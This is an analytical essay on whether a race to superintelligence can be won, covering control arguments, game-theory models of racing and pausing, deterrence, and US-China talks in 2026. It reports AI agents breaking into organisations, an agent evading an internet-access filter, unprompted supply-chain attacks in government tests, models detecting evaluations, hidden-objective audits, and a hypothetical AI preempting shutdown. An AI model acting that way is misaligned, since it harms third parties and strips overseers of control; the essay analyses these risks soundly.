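In 1993, Vinge argued that I. J. Good had captured the essence of the intelligence explosion but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. The machine Good imagined would not be humankind's tool, Vinge wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees."

The comparison leaves out that rabbits didn't make us and had no say in what people want, whereas AI developers choose what to reward their systems for. A newborn baby is a more hopeful example. It is helpless and understands nothing about its parents, yet they get up at night to look after it because evolution produced parents who care about babies. So a weak creature can get what it needs from a much stronger one if something has shaped the stronger one to care about it. Developers would need to shape the machine in this way, since owning it wouldn't be enough.

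Aguirre thinks nobody knows how to do this shaping reliably. Developers can reward a model for saying the right things, but a clever psychopath also knows what other people consider right and can act on it when it suits him. Aguirre expects a very capable system to seek power whatever its final goal, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. He points out that companies already do this. A firm that wants only profit may acquire political influence to weaken the rules that apply to it.

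Even a loyal machine might be hard to direct. Aguirre asks readers to imagine the chief executive of a large company whose staff all work a hundred times faster than she does. One of her working days would be about five months for them, and if she took a week off she would miss two years of their decisions. A superintelligence would also do things she couldn't understand however much time she had, so Aguirre compares its owner to a fern controlling General Motors. The bylaws might require the company to do what the fern wants, but he thinks the word "control" wouldn't apply.

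He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from the theory of control systems. Roughly, a controller needs as many different responses as there are disturbances to cancel. Suppose a system can go wrong in 100 ways, each of which calls for its own correction. A controller that has only 10 corrections can't narrow the possible outcomes to fewer than

100 / 10 = 10

Aguirre infers too much from this law. A thermostat with only two settings, on and off, can keep a living room containing about 10²⁷ molecules of air at 20 degrees, because it doesn't have to control each molecule. An owner who cares about only a few results may likewise need only a few controls, provided that the machine handles the rest without working against the owner. The law rules out supervising everything a superintelligence does, but not giving it a goal. Aguirre says only that the impossibility of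 control "approaches" a mathematical fact. In a note, he hopes that somebody might build a general intelligence by completely different methods and prove that it has certain safety properties.

### Four ways a race could end

Aguirre lists four possible endings for a race to AGI. The competitors might stop, by agreement or because somebody forced them to. One of them might build a strong AGI and use it to stop the others. They might destroy each other's ability to continue. Or several might keep going and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

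Only the second ending looks like winning, and Aguirre asks how the winner would stop the others. He expects that using military force or cyberattacks would escalate into war. He calls it magical thinking to suppose that the machine could persuade other governments to give up, and he is equally scornful of the idea that the winner could buy out its rivals. Persuasion looks a little more plausible than it did when he wrote in 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI systems could out-persuade debate champions, though nobody has tried this on a nuclear power that believes its survival is at stake.

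Rivals can see the machine coming. It threatens its makers' enemies if the makers can control it and everybody if they can't, so governments with nuclear weapons have a strong reason to steal or destroy it.

In the fourth ending, the machines end up in charge because competitors in a hurry skip the careful work that control would require. The machines might not have to seize power. A commander whose enemy makes decisions at machine speed has no time to deliberate, so he takes his own system's advice. The advice keeps proving good, and eventually he does nothing but approve it. Aguirre concludes that the race can end only in catastrophic conflict or in a victory for AI. This conclusion depends on dismissing most versions of the second ending, which he does rather quickly, in a few footnotes.

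Vinge's 1998 story about two states that take very big risks in the last hours of a race lies between Aguirre's third and fourth endings. Vinge thought even a war fought with weapons of mass destruction would probably have little effect on technical progress, but he considered a very fast takeoff during an arms race one of the few really deadly developments. The story also shows how two governments might behave sensibly for years and then lose control in an afternoon because their spies had told each of them how close the other was.

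### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from assumptions that supporters of racing already hold, which are harder for them to reject than Aguirre's view of machines. It argues that anyone who holds these assumptions should conclude that racing is self-defeating, but it doesn't claim that the assumptions are true.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That would require a sudden leap in military capability, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since America couldn't impose its will on a country that can still destroy American cities. The second assumption is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival.

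The first danger is war. If an American machine would soon be able to disarm China, a rational Chinese government would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the machine was ready. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and America would have no reason to race either. America might hide its progress, which would be difficult for a project of that size. Or China might believe that it could still win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Good security doesn't help much, because a rival that can't steal the research has more reason to attack the facilities.

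The second danger is that the state loses control of the machine. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the first assumption makes it worse and more likely. A machine that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it. A sudden leap in capability would also leave little time to test whether the methods that controlled the previous system still worked on the new one.

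The third danger remains even if the machine is perfectly obedient. Whoever gives it orders would have the same advantage over fellow citizens that the country had over its rivals, so a coup would become much easier. People sometimes stop a coup by refusing to obey illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman therefore want the machine to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. This is sensible, but it makes the control problem harder, because people must then trust the machine to recognise a bad order.

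They treat these dangers as three barriers in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has an 80% chance of getting past each barrier once it has passed the ones before. Its chance of getting past all three is then 0.8³, or about 51%.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state would race anyway. America believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of its superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will, and it considers that just as bad whether or not China keeps control. So America builds. But the example leaves out war. If building also carried a 15% chance of an equally terrible war, America's total risk would be

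1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.235

and it would be slightly safer to hold back. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a few percentage points, so the calculation can't settle the question.

In their view, the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. They illustrate this by giving each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back scores 10p on average and racing scores 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so a country could be fairly suspicious of its rival and still hold back. But this result depends on their low score for racing alone, and someone who expects to win safely would put it far above 2.

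Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed model in which losing control can do more harm than winning does good. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C, the expected value of racing for a country certain to come first is 0.85 − 0.15C, which is negative once C is above about 5.7. But when two countries are nearly level and don't fear a catastrophe enough, a race is the only stable outcome in the model, so the danger deters only governments that recognize it.

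### Wooden horses

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she imagines chess champions playing chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The event isn't a chess tournament in the sense that matters to someone who wants a prize. Likewise, the fact that AI companies are going fast doesn't show that going fast is good for them.

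She then compares them to rival cities, each racing to drag a wooden horse through its own gates. Each horse might contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so knowing that its rivals are pulling hard is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse.

People often justify imposing large risks on others, or giving up on an agreement, by saying that AI is a race. Both justifications require the incentives to reward speed, which we can't conclude just from seeing people hurry.

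The Trojan horse comparison is also inaccurate in two ways. Developers have some influence over what they build, whereas the Trojans had none over what was inside the horse because they didn't build it. And an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill people far beyond the place that built it, while the soldiers in the horse attacked only the city that let them in. Those who decline to build a superintelligence would therefore still be in danger from one built by others, which gives them a strong reason to stop the others, and perhaps a reason to gamble on building their own if they can't.

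*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) puts the risk of losing the race first. Supporters of racing often compare an American victory with a Chinese one, but a government that races gets some chance of each. If two countries are equally likely to finish first and either would have an 80% chance of controlling its machine, each has only a 40% chance of both winning and keeping control.

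Their second risk, war, doesn't depend on anyone gaining a decisive advantage. Governments can count missiles but have no good way to measure a rival's AI, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A nuclear power that was falling behind might automate its launch decisions, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that war would follow. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over data centres. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, the first assumption in *The Manhattan Trap* is false, which removes the reason for a preventive war and much of the reason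 for racing.

The third risk is losing control, and Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would increase it. Developers would have less time for safety research and would move people and money out of it. They would also keep more secrets, and American and Chinese researchers would find it harder to work together. Rendall and colleagues argue that Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead to work on safety wouldn't necessarily help, because it would work only if China didn't attack while America pulled ahead and the US government wanted to use its lead that way. They see little sign that the Trump administration does.

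They also describe a possible arms race between people and machines. People who feared that an AI system was about to overpower them might try to shut it down. The system might anticipate this and act first, even if both sides would have preferred to cooperate.

### How much an owner needs to understand

Incomprehensibility makes control harder, because an owner who can't follow a system's reasoning or check its work has fewer ways to direct it. In Aguirre's example, a president asks a superintelligence what to do and receives excellent reasons for signing a treaty. If she can't follow the reasons well enough to test them, she can't tell whether it would have given her equally good reasons for not signing. She still formally makes the decision, but she contributes very little to it.

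The link between failing to understand a machine and losing control of it is real but only moderately strong. Passengers can direct a taxi through a city they don't know because they can recognise the destination and can get out. Similarly, a machine's owner mainly needs to be able to judge its results and to stop it before a bad result becomes permanent. If she can't follow its reasoning, she loses an early warning, which is serious but isn't the same as losing control. If she can't judge the results either, the link becomes very strong, because she wouldn't know that anything needed correcting. Losing control doesn't imply a failure of understanding, however, since a lorry driver whose brakes have failed can understand the situation perfectly.

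The gap may also widen as systems improve. Aguirre points out that engineers usually have to understand aerodynamics better to build a better aeroplane, while developers can build a better AI system without understanding it any better than the last one.

AI companies hope to get around this by having each system help align the next. Aguirre replies with the fern again. It persuades a six-year-old to look after it, and she writes instructions for a seven-year-old, who writes instructions for an eight-year-old, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but he thinks the company will end up caring about the fern only as much as its chief executive happens to care about ferns. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving the original purpose, fourteen handovers would preserve it slightly less than half the time. This estimate is too pessimistic if the people at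 the start of the chain, unlike the fern, can check what comes out at the end. People can check proofs without understanding them, and they can check some of the other things a superintelligence might do, but probably not everything that matters.

Fearon uses the same lack of understanding against the critics. He asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, no one can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues read him as discounting the threat for that reason, and answer that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a good answer, but it applies equally to unimagined benefits.

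### Developers' control of their own systems

Supporters of racing can argue that control will improve along with capability, even if no one could control a superintelligence today. There is evidence for this. In 2022 OpenAI researchers found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but lacked that training. Companies also have a commercial reason to make systems easier to direct, because customers don't want a product that doesn't follow their instructions.

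Researchers have also made progress at finding hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data, did not. This is encouraging for developers, who have such access, although the model was far from superhuman and the teams knew that something might be wrong with it.

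The record of 2026 is less reassuring. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI took another week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Rendall and colleagues cite this case as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

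The most direct evidence on whether control keeps pace with capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unprompted software supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment. The less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, less than a quarter as often, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and safeguards might have stopped many of these attacks. But a builder of superintelligence would need a model aligned well enough to behave without them.

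A good test result would also be weaker evidence than it used to be. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour when they can.

OpenAI slowed down several times in response to problems. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. Within days it said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra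 planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Both sides can cite these events. The critics can say that one of the best-funded AI developers in the world couldn't make its newest model stay within its instructions, well before anyone had built the kind of machine they worry about. The defenders can say that OpenAI discovered the problem before release and accepted a delay, despite being in a race, to deal with it. People lose control of a system when they can no longer direct, correct or stop it. OpenAI sometimes failed to direct its agents in 2026, but it could still stop them. That difference is important, but it is less reassuring because OpenAI took a week to learn that there was something to stop.

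Even steady improvements in safety might not be enough, because companies are also using these systems much more. Suppose that agents take 10 million actions a day and one in a million is seriously harmful, or 10 a day. If developers make each action ten times safer while the number of actions grows a hundredfold, there will be 100 harmful actions a day. Society can live with many small failures, but a single failure by a superintelligence might be impossible to reverse.

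### What would prove the critics wrong

Vinge and Aguirre state the criticism more strongly than the evidence supports. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to humanity's existence or that it is no threat. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. This evidence suggests that the builder might well lose the prize, but doesn't show that it would. That risk is enough to make racing unattractive to a cautious government.

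The criticism would be false if developers could give a superintelligence a goal, confirm that it had adopted that goal, and correct it if it hadn't, and could still do all three after the machine had redesigned itself. Researchers could gather evidence for this before anyone built one. They could plant hidden goals in a series of increasingly capable models and see whether weaker auditors kept finding them, including in models that knew about the audit. They could also see whether figures like the 29.2% fell over several generations with the safeguards off. Falling figures would be much better evidence than a company's assurance, though they wouldn't prove that the next model was safe.

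Technical success would still leave the dangers of war and of a coup. If a country's machine perfectly obeyed a small group of officials, humans would still control the prize, but most of the country's citizens might not feel that they had won anything.

The critics could also be wrong in a way that doesn't help the case for racing. Superintelligence might arrive gradually, with each system only slightly better than the last. Developers would then have time to learn how to control it, and whoever built it first would have a good chance of keeping control. But rivals would also have time to catch up, so being first would bring much less advantage.

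## Whether anyone can stop racing while rivals continue

A government could accept that nobody can say what winning the race means and that whoever builds a superintelligence may lose control of it, but still decide to race. It would only have to believe that its rivals will build one anyway, and that theirs would be worse than its own. Critics of the race find this argument harder to answer than most because it doesn't require anyone to say what winning means.

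### The inevitability argument

Vinge gave a strong version of this reply in his 1993 essay. He thought that if the singularity could happen, it would, even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, applied the argument to China in October 2025, after a group of well-known scientists called for a ban on superintelligence. He warned, in a passage quoted by Roussel and colleagues, that a unilateral ban would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China." By September 2026, Vice President Vance distrusted even AI companies that asked for rules, calling their request a Trojan horse, according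 to Common Dreams.

History only partly supports Vinge. In 1969 President Nixon gave up America's offensive biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme, which fits Vinge's view that rivals carry on. But the United States doesn't seem to have suffered for stopping, since germs make unreliable weapons and it still had nuclear ones. A country may therefore do better to stop even if a rival continues. Whether this applies to superintelligence depends on how bad it would be to come second, and on whether the rivals are really pursuing the same goal.

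### Whether China is racing

American politicians have China in mind as the rival, but its government seems more interested in using AI than in building a superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030. A month later, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in Foreign Affairs, argued that the United States was chasing AGI while China put existing AI to work. Asia Times makes a similar case, citing China's use of AI in factories, logistics and city management and its lead in adopting industrial robots.

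In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum went further and argued that nobody was yet in a race to AGI. They noted that governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between rival labs and countries, and companies let anyone download many leading models, all of which would be odd in a real race. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who found nothing in China's public rhetoric or known investments to suggest that it was racing to AGI.

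Some of this evidence does not rule out a race, because it also applies to the United States. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were plainly competing to build AGI in 2025, even though American researchers moved between labs and the US government paid for little of the work. Companies can race without much government help. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence that year, with more than $53 billion of investment. At least one large Chinese company therefore says it has the same goal as Meta.

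The writer Dan Wang takes a position in between in his 2025 letter on China, which the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes at length. He thinks Chinese labs are behind American ones, though not by years, and are chasing them doggedly. But he doubts that American labs could keep superintelligence to themselves if they got it first, because the United States couldn't keep the atomic bomb to itself. He would prefer the two countries to try to "win the AI future", which includes getting companies and workers to use the technology. That slogan is about as vague as "winning the AI race", but it doesn't require either country to come first.

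A rival that wants superintelligence may also be unable to build it soon. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* examines the advantages Americans often attribute to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. A few well-known researchers have gone home to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Tests have consistently placed Chinese models months behind American ones.

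Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, concludes that the fear of losing to China is largely psychological. Similarly, in 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful, but the United States still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built more of its own.

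China could be racing even though it is behind, as Scott was when he trailed Amundsen to the South Pole. The evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are trying to reach superintelligence, that their government has mostly had other priorities, and that a shortage of chips is holding the companies back. This is a reason for the United States to watch China closely, but a fairly weak reason to hurry. The Chinese government's priorities could also change if the US government convinced it that superintelligence would decide everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that this could make the race a self-fulfilling prophecy.

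### Four versions of the same game

Supporters of racing usually see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with that game and change its payoffs in three steps. The table gives one country's payoff in each version.

| Version of the game | Neither races | Only you race | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
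| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

When both rivals race, the payoff is lower because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and building an obedient machine would directly prevent only one of them. Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research helps developers recognize when a system is too dangerous to continue with, which is little help to a company that can't stop without falling behind. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

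Racing alone has less benefit because a lead may not let the winner dominate anyone. For example, a rival could steal the leader's model, and AI companies' security isn't yet good enough to stop a determined state.

The change to the first column matters most. In the third version, a country that races never does worse than one that holds back. It gets 3 whether it races or holds back against a rival that holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if it races against a rival that races. Holding back becomes the better choice against a rival that also holds back only when the benefits of cooperation raise the payoff for both holding back from 3 to 5. This makes the race a trust dilemma, like the one in *The Manhattan Trap*. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, a country should hold back when p is above 1/3, because 5p is then more than 3p + (1 − p). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn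 that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the exact fraction should not be taken seriously. But for any payoffs in the same order, there is some level of trust above which holding back is better.

Countries would need to check that others were keeping an agreement. Inspectors can find large data centres fairly easily, but better algorithms may eventually let a country build dangerous systems with less hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for punishing a country that cheats, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

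They also take no position on the hardest case, in which a country's rival is certain to race whatever happens. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. That is reasonable, but someone who doesn't believe it can point to the last two columns of their table, where racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. In a footnote, they allow that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's domination. If so, a race between the two countries should score below 0, and holding back would be better even against a rival that is certain to race.

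### A model in which pausing can pay

Roussel and colleagues try to calculate how bad a catastrophe must seem before a pause is in a country's own interest. Their model has two countries, a front-runner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. A safe win scores 1. A safe loss scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means the winner takes everything. A catastrophe scores −C for both. The winner's machine causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if the winner raced, and never if the winner paused.

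If both countries make the same choice and the front-runner's lead in capability is Δ, its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where σ is larger when the outcome is more uncertain. Racing against a rival that pauses is like having an extra 0.15 of capability. With σ = 0.1 and two equal countries, the one that races alone wins about 82% of the time instead of 50%.

Suppose that the winner takes everything. If both countries pause, each scores 0.5 on average. A country that races while the other pauses scores

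0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

which is below 0.5 once C is above about 1.6. If the rival is racing, a country scores 0.425 − 0.15C by racing too and 0.182 − 0.1227C by pausing, so pausing is better only when C is above about 8.9. The table shows how these thresholds change for two equal countries, using the formulas in the paper's appendix.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C above which pausing is better if the rival pauses | C above which pausing is better if the rival races |
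|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call the region between the two thresholds Trust, because each country will pause if it is confident that the other will. They call the region below the lower threshold Preemption, where both countries race, and the region above the higher one Safe Harmony, where both pause regardless of what they expect each other to do.

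A fourth world, Subversion, appears when one country is ahead. With a lead of 0.2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader prefers to pause once C is above about 1.4, even if the laggard is racing. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. The leader therefore has more reason to pause than the laggard in this model, whereas Trump treats America's lead as a reason to carry on.

The model's weakest assumption is that a country that pauses against an equal, racing rival still builds superintelligence first 18% of the time, and that its machine is then perfectly safe. Such a country is still developing superintelligence, but very carefully. If it really stopped, the rival would certainly win and the risk of catastrophe would stay at 15%. The country would score −0.15C, compared with 0.425 − 0.15C for racing, so racing would be better however terrible the catastrophe was.

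The model therefore supports an agreement to stop much more strongly than stopping alone. A country might still have a reason to stop alone if its rival would take more care once it had nobody to race. For example, if the rival's risk fell from 15% to 10%, stopping alone would be better for any C above 8.5.

C is also hard to estimate because it compares a catastrophe with a safe victory, and so depends on what victory would be worth. On Bostrom's simplest figures, a catastrophe takes 40 years of life from the average person and success adds 1,360. If losing safely were no better or worse than having no superintelligence, C would be 40/1,360, or about 0.03, and both countries would race. Someone who expects much less from a superhuman world could easily put C above 10.

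Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly recognise the danger, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and little of their evidence is about decision-makers in Beijing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. This helps predict what the leaders will do only if they see the payoffs the same way.

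### Threatening the data centres

A country that can't trust its rival to stop might try to force it to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes doing this by threat, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state came close to building a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They would start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks if necessary, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Because every state would expect this, none would try for a monopoly.

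Under this plan, each country tries to stop anyone from building superintelligence instead of racing to build it first. Unlike a treaty, it doesn't require the countries to trust each other. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it could last. Better chips and algorithms would gradually make huge data centres less necessary, leaving rivals with fewer obvious targets. AI might also make the projects hard to hack. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there.

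MAIM would also require leaders everywhere to believe that a data centre could provoke an attack, just as nuclear deterrence depends on leaders understanding that an attack will bring retaliation. A government that considered superintelligence science fiction might build towards it without realising that anyone would feel threatened.

A second article from the Lowy Institute argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence doesn't apply to AGI. Nuclear weapons produced a stalemate because neither side could use them without being destroyed. But if the first country to build AGI gained an overwhelming advantage, each side would want to launch its own system first, even if it was unfinished and unsafe. The article calls this the "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology is dangerous but fear the other side's success more.

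This is a strong objection to relying on a balance between two finished machines, but a weaker one to MAIM, which would stop the machine before it was finished. Under either plan, though, a country that failed to notice a secret AI project might have no second chance, whereas a country that survives a nuclear attack can still retaliate. The objection also assumes that whoever builds the machine can control it. If launching the machine would probably destroy the country that launched it as well, hurrying to be first makes no sense, though frightened governments might do it anyway.

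### Calls to stop and calls to slow down

Few of the proposals that people have tried to put into practice would replace the goal of being first. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the companies didn't pause, and a pause of that length would only have delayed the same race.

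The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 was more ambitious. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers. The ban would replace being first with another goal, because no country could build superintelligence until both conditions were met. The public seems fairly sympathetic. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the statement included no way to make Alibaba or Meta comply.

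Amodei asked for less in September 2026, when he proposed moving more slowly towards the same goal. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title closely resembles that of the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier", offered outside auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems, much like its employees have. It asked other companies to do the same. Common Dreams reports that Altman agreed within an hour and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

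Amodei also wrote, in the passage Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise the Chinese projects would pull ahead. But using up the whole lead would be dangerous. The leader would end up level with its rival, and in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two level teams that know each other's capabilities take no precautions at all. A sensible leader would have to stop slowing down well before its lead ran out.

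Nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. When Qian put the question to several people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, none had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. This seems likely, because people who can't say how large a lead they need can always ask for a larger one.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Good auditors might make each company's systems safer, but they don't necessarily stop a company from racing its rivals.

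OpenAI went further that autumn, at least in what it published. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and it rejects a race with a single winner. If every developer observed such a limit, people might never reach the singularity in Vinge's sense, or would at least approach it much more slowly. No other leading developer's proposal comes as close to accepting the critics' argument.

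The difficulty is measuring how far ahead of people a machine is. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N word fragments that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of ¼ would have a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Companies now do much of their training after a model has learned to predict text. Qian cites an estimate that this later stage will take 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. This training can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit based mainly on perplexity might therefore miss some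 of the abilities that worry people most.

OpenAI also wants companies and countries to keep competing. It says its pause in September had real drawbacks, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards. The original problem therefore remains under the proposal, because a company that kept to the limit alone could fall behind one that didn't.

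### Washington and Beijing

Only governments could impose a limit on every company. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 24 September 2026, Roytburg (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*) reported that the two countries had just held another AI dialogue, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. A day later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders also agreed on a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express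 Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described modest aims before the next summit: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). A warning might have been useful in July, during the attack on Hugging Face. A government that saw such an attack coming from abroad could easily mistake it for a deliberate one.

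Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions. But he also said the agreement wouldn't affect the competition for AI supremacy and that American labs had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

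The two governments left this agreement out of their written statements, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would check compliance or which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A commander who approves every recommendation is still involved in the decision, so both countries could comply with the agreement while their machines effectively ran a war.

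Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. This was a real change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. China's state news agency gave a broader account of the talks than Bessent had. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes the agency's report that Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

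If both governments meant that seriously, they would have a goal other than being first, and neither could achieve it alone. So far they have agreed on how to use some military systems and how to talk about accidents, but they are still competing over what to build. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. When Trump spoke on 20 November, nobody had said what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.
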